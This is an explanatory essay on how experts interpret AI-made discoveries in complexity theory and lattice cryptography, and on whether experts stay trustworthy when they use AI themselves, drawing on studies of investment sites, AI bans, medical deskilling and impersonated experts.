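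In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a method that does avoid it, with a Lean proof, and Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards. Within days, Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had already posted new proofs that aimed for simplicity instead of the fastest possible method. He recommended O'Donnell's to anyone who wanted to understand the result. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described a simpler proof.

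Fortnow also explained that results that had assumed the hypothesis had lost their support but might still be true. He added that the new method gave no improvement for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many switches. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every combination when a puzzle has fewer than 2^131071 switches and rules, a threshold that OpenAI's paper does not state. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the discovery overturned a 27-year-old hypothesis without making any real puzzle easier to solve. Someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof could easily have thought it had practical uses.

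Explanations then spread outwards, much as Katz and Lazarsfeld described. Siggy, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, outlined the argument in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis* (2026) for readers who had come to it through puzzles. Quanta Magazine covers news in mathematics and AI in a weekly dispatch, *Transformation*.

Experts were better at explaining what the proof meant than at judging whether the hypothesis was true. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch, who shares the blog with Fortnow, published notes he had written two years earlier on why theorists believed two similar conjectures. He mainly cited his own opinion and many people's failure to find faster methods. Many failures by people with similar training are weaker evidence than they appear because, like the opinions of a guru's followers, they aren't independent.

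### How the public learned what a lattice attack meant

Almost everyone depends on encryption. Lattice cryptography hides messages using regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the grid point nearest to a given position is very hard. NIST, the US standards agency, has based two standards on it, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which are meant to resist future quantum computers.

On 16 November 2026 Anthropic sent several cryptographers results about lattices that an internal Claude model had found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes two weeks of rumours before the results came out, including false claims that AI had broken RSA, an older encryption method in wide use. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi wrote that he had seen a "very significant" result, but that it did not concern RSA.

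Some of the field's leading researchers then formed a panel, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). Otto (2026) reported its launch on 29 November in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. Its 21 named members came from places such as MIT, Stanford and IBM Research, and served in a personal capacity. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers and the panel published *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

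The most prominent result was an attack that would run on a quantum computer in quasi-polynomial time, meaning the work grows roughly like n^(log n) as a size parameter n increases. If the work were exactly n^(log n), with logarithms to base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 would raise it from 2^64 steps to 2^81. To a theorist, this is an enormous improvement over an attack that takes 2ⁿ steps, which would go from 2^256 to 2^512.

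But the NIST standards keep n at 256 and increase a different number to become more secure, and the computation needed for the attack rises steeply with that number. CIRG estimated that attacking even the weakest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, while the observable universe contains about 2^266 atoms. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and nobody is close to being able to run even those.

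The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards and to choose the highest security level they could support. It also expected researchers to improve the attack soon and urged NIST to standardise alternatives based on other mathematics, even if they were less efficient. On 3 December NIST (2026) announced that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards.

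### Why people accepted the panel's verdict

Journalists adopted the panel's interpretation almost immediately. In *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR, Brumfiel (2026) reported that experts saw no immediate risk and that the attack might never be usable. Nobody seems to have polled the public, so it is clear only that journalists believed the panel.

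They had good reasons to. A reporter can confirm in minutes that someone is a professor of cryptography at MIT, and other cryptographers already regarded these people as authorities on lattices. The papers were also public, so any cryptographer who thought the panel was wrong could have shown why.

The members had a stake in lattice cryptography, however. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM Research helped design both standards, and others had built their careers on lattices. But the members also predicted better attacks and called for alternatives, which people who only wanted to protect lattice cryptography would be unlikely to do.

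The agreement between sources was weaker evidence than it looked. *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026) cited Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT as saying that the work would not threaten today's encryption. Kalai is a member of the panel, so readers of both the article and the assessment partly heard from the same source twice. NIST had chosen the standards it was defending, and its short statement gives no technical analysis. By Goldman's test, the statement adds much evidence only if NIST would have reached a different conclusion had the panel been mistaken.

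According to a footnote in the assessment, the panel's members themselves used AI models to improve the attack and estimate its cost. The estimate that showed the public was safe therefore came partly from the kind of system that had caused the alarm.

The website CIRGRGRGRGRGRG parodies the idea of a review group by describing a group that reviews a group that reviews a group, and so on back to the original. Hume's critics noticed the same regress, since somebody has to decide who is fit to judge. The parody also announces an attack on the cipher AES-128 that needs 2^200 steps of preparation. Guessing the key would take at most 2^128 steps, so the example illustrates well how an attack can be real but useless.

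### When experts cannot see the evidence

That same week, a second set of discoveries caused much more confusion. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed findings that affected some encryption already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but did not reveal the findings. The National Security Agency (NSA) separately urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to switch quickly to quantum-resistant methods. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, according to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026).

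Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, describes how well-informed people responded when they had to guess. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that RSA and elliptic-curve encryption were affected. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, tried to work out the secret by looking at which methods the NSA had told operators to remove. The security writer Bruce Schneier passed on a source's claim that one widely used curve was "broken", but added that cryptographers use the word differently from most people.

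All four had credentials and long track records, but readers had no way to reconcile what they wrote. Academic cryptographers mostly kept quiet, and Soghoian understands that those who knew the details had promised to keep them secret. The most useful technical information came from the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the agency had proposed rules giving it a "first look" at any future findings by the AI companies. Such rules could let the NSA decide which experts are allowed to explain a discovery.

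The comparison isn't perfect, because the secret findings may be more serious than the lattice attack, which would have given people more reason to worry. But the same field had produced a clear public explanation only days before. The panel's influence seems to have come from the published papers as well as its members' reputations.

### Could a machine do the explaining?

Thurston's argument only requires that humans understand the result, not that a human explain it, so it does not guarantee human mathematicians a role. If Claude had given the young Fortnow the intuition he lacked, Thurston would have had no reason to count that as less progress.

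AI systems already do some of the explaining. Many readers complained that OpenAI's papers were badly written, and Fortnow found that Claude wrote them up better. He also recommends that readers stuck on a step of a proof ask an AI, which is often easier than reaching the author. He hopes for simpler versions "written by humans or human-AI collaborations". One anonymous reader asked why anyone should still write blog posts if they would all end by telling people to use a language model.

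A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a more traditional forecast, apparently Gasarch's, that humans will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening accounts. But it also quotes him asking why OpenAI hadn't used Claude to write the papers, since Claude had produced a better version of one as soon as Fortnow asked. The website Hexagon, which hosts Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), labels the paper "Primarily AI-generated text" and lists its level of human understanding as "some parts".

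An AI's explanation can be wrong even if the proof is right, because Lean checks only the proof. Shortly after the Jacobian counterexample appeared, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample, although another Claude model had helped find one days earlier. A system that searches for recent news could avoid this mistake. An intuitive account that misrepresents how a proof works would be harder to notice, and a novice would have no means of checking it.

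In these cases, people rather than machines decided which discoveries mattered. Tao, O'Donnell and the cryptographers all chose what to explain, and they chose famous problems or widely used standards. Most of the 722 manuscripts got no comparable explanation. A model could try to rank them, but it might only learn to predict what mathematicians would cite, as it might with research ideas in general.

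Even if human experts remain the main interpreters in these fields, they may not in others. Mathematicians can settle whether a proof is correct and then argue about what it means. They also largely agree on which experts to ask. When OpenAI wanted outsiders to study its refutation, it asked Impagliazzo and Paturi, who had proposed the hypothesis, and Ryan Williams of MIT, who is also a member of CIRG. But if a machine reported that a common sweetener was dangerous, no program could check the claim against a set of axioms. Toxicologists, nutritionists and the manufacturer's own scientists would probably disagree first about who should assess the claim and then about the claim itself.

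## Can experts stay trustworthy when they use AI themselves?

The cryptographers who calmed fears about the lattice attack disclosed in a footnote that they had used AI models to estimate how much computation it would take. Other experts may not disclose their use of AI. A doctor, analyst or columnist can now sign work done largely by a machine, so someone who deliberately chose a human source may get a machine's judgement instead. Experts are still doing their job if they check the machine's draft against their own knowledge, but not if they sign it unread.

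### Weaker articles, wider coverage

The website Seeking Alpha publishes analyses of companies, written by outside contributors for investors. Four accounting researchers, Mark Bradshaw, Chenyang Ma, Benjamin Yost and Yuan Zou, ran about 76,000 of its articles through commercial AI detectors. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem*, the share that seemed AI-assisted rose quickly from about 1.6 per cent to 13.5 per cent after ChatGPT's launch, then dropped steeply once the site equated AI use with plagiarism and banned it in 2023. Contributors who took up AI published 33.1 per cent more articles than those who did not.

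The researchers compared trading in a company's shares during the ten minutes before and after an article appeared. Volume rose by 15.6 per cent after human-written articles and by 8.0 per cent after AI-assisted ones. The AI-assisted articles also drew fewer comments and became Editor's Picks less often. They got a stronger reaction when written by contributors with at least 18 months' experience on the site than by those who had joined just after ChatGPT's launch. The experienced contributors may have corrected the machine's drafts, but investors may also have paid more attention to contributors they knew.

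Yet the market as a whole seems to have benefited. At the peak of AI use, the share of companies that received coverage rose from roughly 40 to 47 per cent, and contributors wrote about more small companies that analysts had neglected. Liquidity, the ease of trading shares without moving their price, improved by 5 to 6 per cent.

Suppose contributors cover 400 of 1,000 companies, and each human article gives investors 10 units of useful information. If AI helps them cover another 70 companies with articles worth 5 units each, the average falls to about 9.3 units per article, but the total rises from 4,000 to 4,350. Even a mediocre report can make an obscure company's shares easier to trade. Buyers bid low when they worry that the seller knows something bad about the company, and a public report narrows the difference in what they know. But using AI to replace good articles lowers the total,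 and 70 such replacements would cancel the gain from the 70 new articles.

### The same tools on two investment sites

In *AI, Opinion Ecosystems, and Finance* (2026), Hirshleifer, Peng and colleagues compared Seeking Alpha with WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum known for jokes and risky bets. They found signs that AI improved reasoning on Seeking Alpha but distorted beliefs on WallStreetBets.

Seeking Alpha and WallStreetBets have different rules. Seeking Alpha has more than 60 editors who review articles before publication. Contributors can use a pen name, but they must tell the site who they are, keep to one account and disclose any holdings in the companies they cover. On WallStreetBets, posts appear instantly, and users can stay anonymous and run several accounts.

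People also used AI for different purposes. In a December 2025 draft, Hirshleifer and colleagues reported that Seeking Alpha's contributors were 22 per cent more likely to use AI when writing about a company they had not covered in the previous six months. On WallStreetBets, AI use was 44 to 55 per cent above average after small investors had been buying a share heavily. Commenters there echoed the mood of AI-written posts at least twice as strongly as the mood of other posts, and the odds of an extreme jump in the share price rose by 44 per cent over the following week.

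On Seeking Alpha, share prices rose by about 0.35 per cent in the week after very favourable AI-assisted articles, while the tone of other articles did not predict price changes. The weak response in trading volume may therefore partly reflect readers' distrust. If investors ignored an accurate article because it read like a chatbot's work, trading would barely respond at first and the price would catch up later. Trading costs would typically have exceeded the gain, though, because the gap between buying and selling prices averaged 0.41 per cent for the shares that Seeking Alpha covered.

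The difference between the sites may come from their users as well as from the editors. Seeking Alpha's average reader is 46 and has $1.5 million to invest, whereas 72 per cent of WallStreetBets users in a 2020 survey were under 29. WallStreetBets users also turned to AI after a surge of buying, so wild price movements might have followed whatever they wrote.

### What happens when a site bans AI

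By the end of 2024, the AI share on Seeking Alpha had fallen to about 3 per cent. The ban evidently changed behaviour, although some contributors may only have become better at evading detectors.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, banned ChatGPT's answers soon after the chatbot appeared. *Unraveling the Impact* compares activity on the site after the ban with activity on a Reddit programming forum. Stack Overflow's answers became longer and more complex and received more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer newcomers contributed. In a related experiment with 440 participants, contributors made more effort to display their knowledge when a site restricted AI. That effort may help readers find experts, although people who know little can also write long answers.

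The ban may not have caused all of the drop in participation. *Stack Overflow is not dead yet* confirms that contributions were falling before ChatGPT's release and fell faster afterward. The comparison with Reddit removes ChatGPT's effect only if ChatGPT drew people away from both sites equally.

Results differed in other communities on the same network. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) found that bans across Stack Exchange increased the number of questions but reduced the proportion that got a satisfactory answer in the expected time. Both effects appeared only in communities outside science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A ban can apparently attract people who want a human answer, but they may have to wait for it.

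Banning AI can also make experts' work worse. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*. Financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate.

A ban also needs people to enforce it. Gilbert writes that the volunteers who moderate AskHistorians used to spend their time judging expertise and now also have to judge whether a human wrote the answer. They have to work fast, because Reddit promotes answers that collect upvotes early, and a chatbot finishes long before a historian does. If a poster needs one minute to generate an answer and a moderator needs ten to check it, one poster could keep ten moderators busy.

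People accused of using AI are often real experts, and one was a famous historian who had contributed for years. Gilbert adds that accusations fall disproportionately on people who are still learning English and people with disabilities. The moderators sometimes ban real people by mistake, and some of those people leave even though they can appeal, so enforcement can drive away the experts it is meant to protect.

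Experts may leave for other reasons too. According to InfrastructureNews' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* (2026), Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland found that respected Stack Overflow users began withdrawing faster in 2022. Ching thinks expert-looking AI answers made these users' knowledge less visible, but ChatGPT was released only at the end of that year, so it cannot explain the departures before then.

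### Do experts lose skills they stop using?

An expert who relies on AI for years might lose the ability to check it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. From then on, doctors used it for only some patients, depending on the date of the examination.

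Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. Zhou (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 per cent of the later ones. Allowing for chance, the true fall could be between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

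Since nobody randomly assigned patients to the "before" and "after" groups, something else may have changed. More of the later patients were men, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. Zhou's major concern is that the groups may have differed in other ways that the researchers could not adjust for. The study also did not report how long the doctors spent looking. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the software arrived, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that people with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests they may only have changed their habits.

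A Norwegian trial supports that suggestion. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they used the software and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Less experienced doctors showed no loss either. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unassisted work, so they may have become only temporarily less watchful. But the Norwegian trial does not rule out a real loss among experienced doctors, because its result is also compatible with a fall to about 23 per cent.

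*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, describes a three-year study that found no decline in unassisted detection, though the software's developers were on the study's research team. In October 2026, *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

If the software is always on, patients may not care how well a doctor performs without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. But a less watchful doctor is less likely to catch the software's mistakes. Allan Tucker of Brunel University points out that doctors may also feel safer agreeing with a machine than defending a decision to overrule it.

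### Where will new experts learn?

Today's senior experts learned their work before they had AI tools, but their successors may have fewer jobs in which to learn it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 per cent lower than it would have been had it kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses. Other changes in the exposed occupations may account for some of the difference. Still, a firm that hires eight trainees instead of ten saves money immediately, and may discover only fifteen years later that it has too few people who can check AI's work.

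Trainees who do get hired may learn less from their work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly gave some programmers an AI assistant while they learned an unfamiliar code library. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, reports that the assistant lowered average scores on a later quiz. Programmers who asked it for explanations still learned the library, while those who had it write or debug the code did far worse. The programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious to begin with. Yao also describes a school experiment that avoids this problem because the researchers assigned the tools. Students with an ordinary ChatGPT interface did 48 per cent better in mathematics practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. An AI tutor that gave hints improved practice results without lowering exam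 grades.

In professional work, AI may help people who are already experts learn more. David Autor and colleagues ran a three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers, summarised in The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). AI improved the lawyers' work by about a third of a standard deviation, and junior lawyers gained most. When the researchers took the AI away, senior lawyers who had used it still did 0.45 standard deviations better than those who had not, but juniors showed no average gain. According to Yao, the juniors' scores were more often poor or good, which suggests that some had learned from the AI and others had relied on it to think for them.

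Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* describes a University of Minnesota experiment in which students who used AI early in a project did not reason worse later without it. But a single project is a short test compared with the years it takes to train a lawyer.

Yao's own study followed 10,419 people on Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Some began solving more problems at the first attempt with less trial and error, as people would if a chatbot were helping. Among users who had not reached two elite contests that ban AI, those who showed this pattern more strongly improved slightly more slowly, losing about 6 per cent of the average gain. Those who had reached the contests showed no clear loss. The prospect of a supervised contest may have made them practise properly, but Yao's results also fit a simpler explanation, that the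 qualifying rounds eliminated people who had relied on AI in practice. Either way, employers can learn something about a programmer from the contests that they can no longer learn from a record of solved problems.

### Could shared knowledge collapse?

Experts learn from one another, so if many stop learning, even those who continue may suffer. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models this danger mathematically. In the model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and knowledge of the particular case, such as a patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful. People who study a case learn some of both, and a little of the general knowledge they gain reaches everyone else.

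AI supplies advice about the particular case. This gives people less reason to study, and they do not take into account what their study would have added to everyone else's knowledge. In a simplified version of the model by Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, general knowledge settles where additions balance losses:

long-run stock = yearly additions ÷ share lost each year

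Suppose a profession has 100 units of general knowledge. Each year it loses 10 per cent as the world changes and adds 10 new units. If AI halves its members' effort, they add only 5 units a year and the stock gradually falls to 50. With less general knowledge, studying a case becomes less rewarding, so members study even less and the stock falls further. It can eventually reach zero, but only if the AI is accurate enough and members respond to it by sharply reducing their effort.

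In the model, more accurate AI makes people better off up to a point and worse off beyond it. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) derives a drastic policy from this, a temporary moratorium on AI agents followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi consider this policy politically infeasible. It would also give some patients worse advice today for the sake of others' knowledge later.

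Kallel and El Louadi mainly object that nobody has measured how much people reduce their effort. They cite research in which questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The model would predict this drop, but programmers may have moved the same discussions into private chats. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that generations in the model never overlap, so older people can't teach younger ones.

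The basic model also assumes that all new general knowledge starts with people, which is hard to accept now that AI systems have produced new mathematics, such as the Lean-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026. In an extension by Acemoglu and colleagues, machine-generated knowledge keeps the stock of knowledge above zero, but the stock can still shrink if machines cannot fully replace what people contributed. The most useful result in practice seems to be that better sharing of what people learn always helps. AskHistorians moderators contribute a little to this sharing when they keep good answers visible.

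### Copied and invented experts

Fraudsters can impersonate even honest, skilled experts. In 2024, fake videos showed the British television doctor Hilary Jones promoting a supposed cure for high blood pressure. Such impersonation exploits the trust an expert has earned and also harms the expert, because viewers who discover the fraud may doubt the next genuine video.

When someone invents an expert instead of impersonating a real one, there is no victim who might complain. In 2025 Wired and Business Insider removed articles by Margaux Blanchard, a freelance writer who apparently did not exist. This is a problem for Mukunda's claim that institutions can vouch for people, since readers had trusted the magazines to know who their writers were. An editor can prevent such cases by making a video call and asking for references, but a reporter who wants a quick quotation by email may do neither.

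Some experts now sell access to AI models trained on their work. In *I was one of the internet's first influencers*, a 2026 commentary for Fortune, David Bennahum argues that such models let people with deep knowledge help far more people than they could meet. Bennahum runs Onix, a company in this business, and has a commercial interest in the claim. The commentary's main example is the psychologist Becky Kennedy, whose parenting service Good Inside has sold more than 100,000 subscriptions and took in $34 million in a year. Subscribers can use an AI model of Kennedy's advice at any hour.

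The revenue does not show how much subscribers value the model, because the model is only part of the subscription. The model probably learned from more than Kennedy's work, although Bennahum writes that it learned "exclusively" from the psychologist. A language model needs far more text than one person produces just to write fluently. When Kennedy's work does not cover a question, the answer may come from other sources but still carry Kennedy's name. An AI copy may be a convenient way to look up what an expert has already said, but a parent who asks it something new cannot easily tell whether Kennedy would agree with the reply.

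### What identity checks and provenance records prove

Provenance, the record of who or what made something, can settle some of these doubts. A camera or publisher can use a secret key to attach a digital signature to a file. Anyone can then confirm that the key's holder signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. Readers still have to trust whoever verified the key holder's identity. The signature also can't show whether the photographer staged the scene. And because websites often strip these records, a picture without one may be genuine.

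An identity check verifies the person more than the work. Seeking Alpha privately links each pen name to a real person who can lose their account, and a medical register confirms that a doctor is licensed. Either check would have made it harder to pass off an invented expert as real.

Neither method can show that a person exercised judgement. A radiologist with a valid licence can sign a machine's report without looking at the scan, and software that records every keystroke cannot tell whether someone is composing a text or copying out a chatbot's answer. Conversely, an expert may work out the conclusion alone and then let a machine write every sentence. Proof that the author is human is therefore a poor substitute for evidence of what that person contributed.

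An expert's contribution to machine-drafted work is measurable. Suppose a machine drafts 100 reports and 10 contain a serious error. An expert who approves them all leaves 90 correct. A second expert who fixes 6 of the errors but spoils 2 good reports leaves 94 correct, and a third who fixes 2 and spoils 5 leaves 87. If all three sign every report, a reader who sees only the signatures cannot tell which expert did best.

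### The value of a famous name

When a doctor is fully booked, patients go to other doctors. AI copies of a few famous experts could serve almost everyone, because they would have no such limit. Fame may also lead to more fame, as popularity did in the experiment with unknown bands. If experts become famous in the same way, the most famous will be good but not necessarily the best, and capable newcomers will struggle to get noticed.

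Concentration also removes independent opinions. If a million parents consult copies of one psychologist, their agreement counts as one opinion, like that of the followers of Goldman's guru. But a famous expert has more people watching for mistakes and more to lose from being caught.

How much that protects readers depends on the chance of being caught. Suppose an expert earns $100,000 a year from subscribers and expects to do so for another ten years. A company offers $150,000 for praise that its product does not deserve. If exposure would end the expert's career, certain exposure would cost $1 million, and even a selfish expert would refuse. If the chance of exposure is only 10 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000 and the selfish expert accepts. The loss of future income deters the expert only if:

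chance of exposure × future income > payment

Experts who use AI can abuse their subscribers' trust without taking a bribe from a company. They can stop checking AI-generated drafts and keep charging the same fee. Subscribers may not notice for years, especially in fields where mistakes take a long time to appear.

Rules could raise the chance of exposure, but researchers have measured the effects of bans much better than those of disclosure or audits. Experiments on disclosure mostly measure how readers react to a label. Readers usually rate the same text lower when it carries the label, which gives experts a reason to hide their use of AI. These experiments do not show whether having to disclose AI use makes experts check the output more carefully.

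Audits test an expert's work directly. Zhou's hospital tracks how many adenomas each doctor finds and how long the doctor spends looking, then helps those with low detection rates improve, though Zhou does not report how well this works. For experts who review a machine's drafts, an auditor could plant known errors and count how many each expert catches. Airports already test security screeners in a similar way, with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Experts who did well could publish their scores. But these tests cost money, and experts have little reason to pay for them if their readers never ask for a score.
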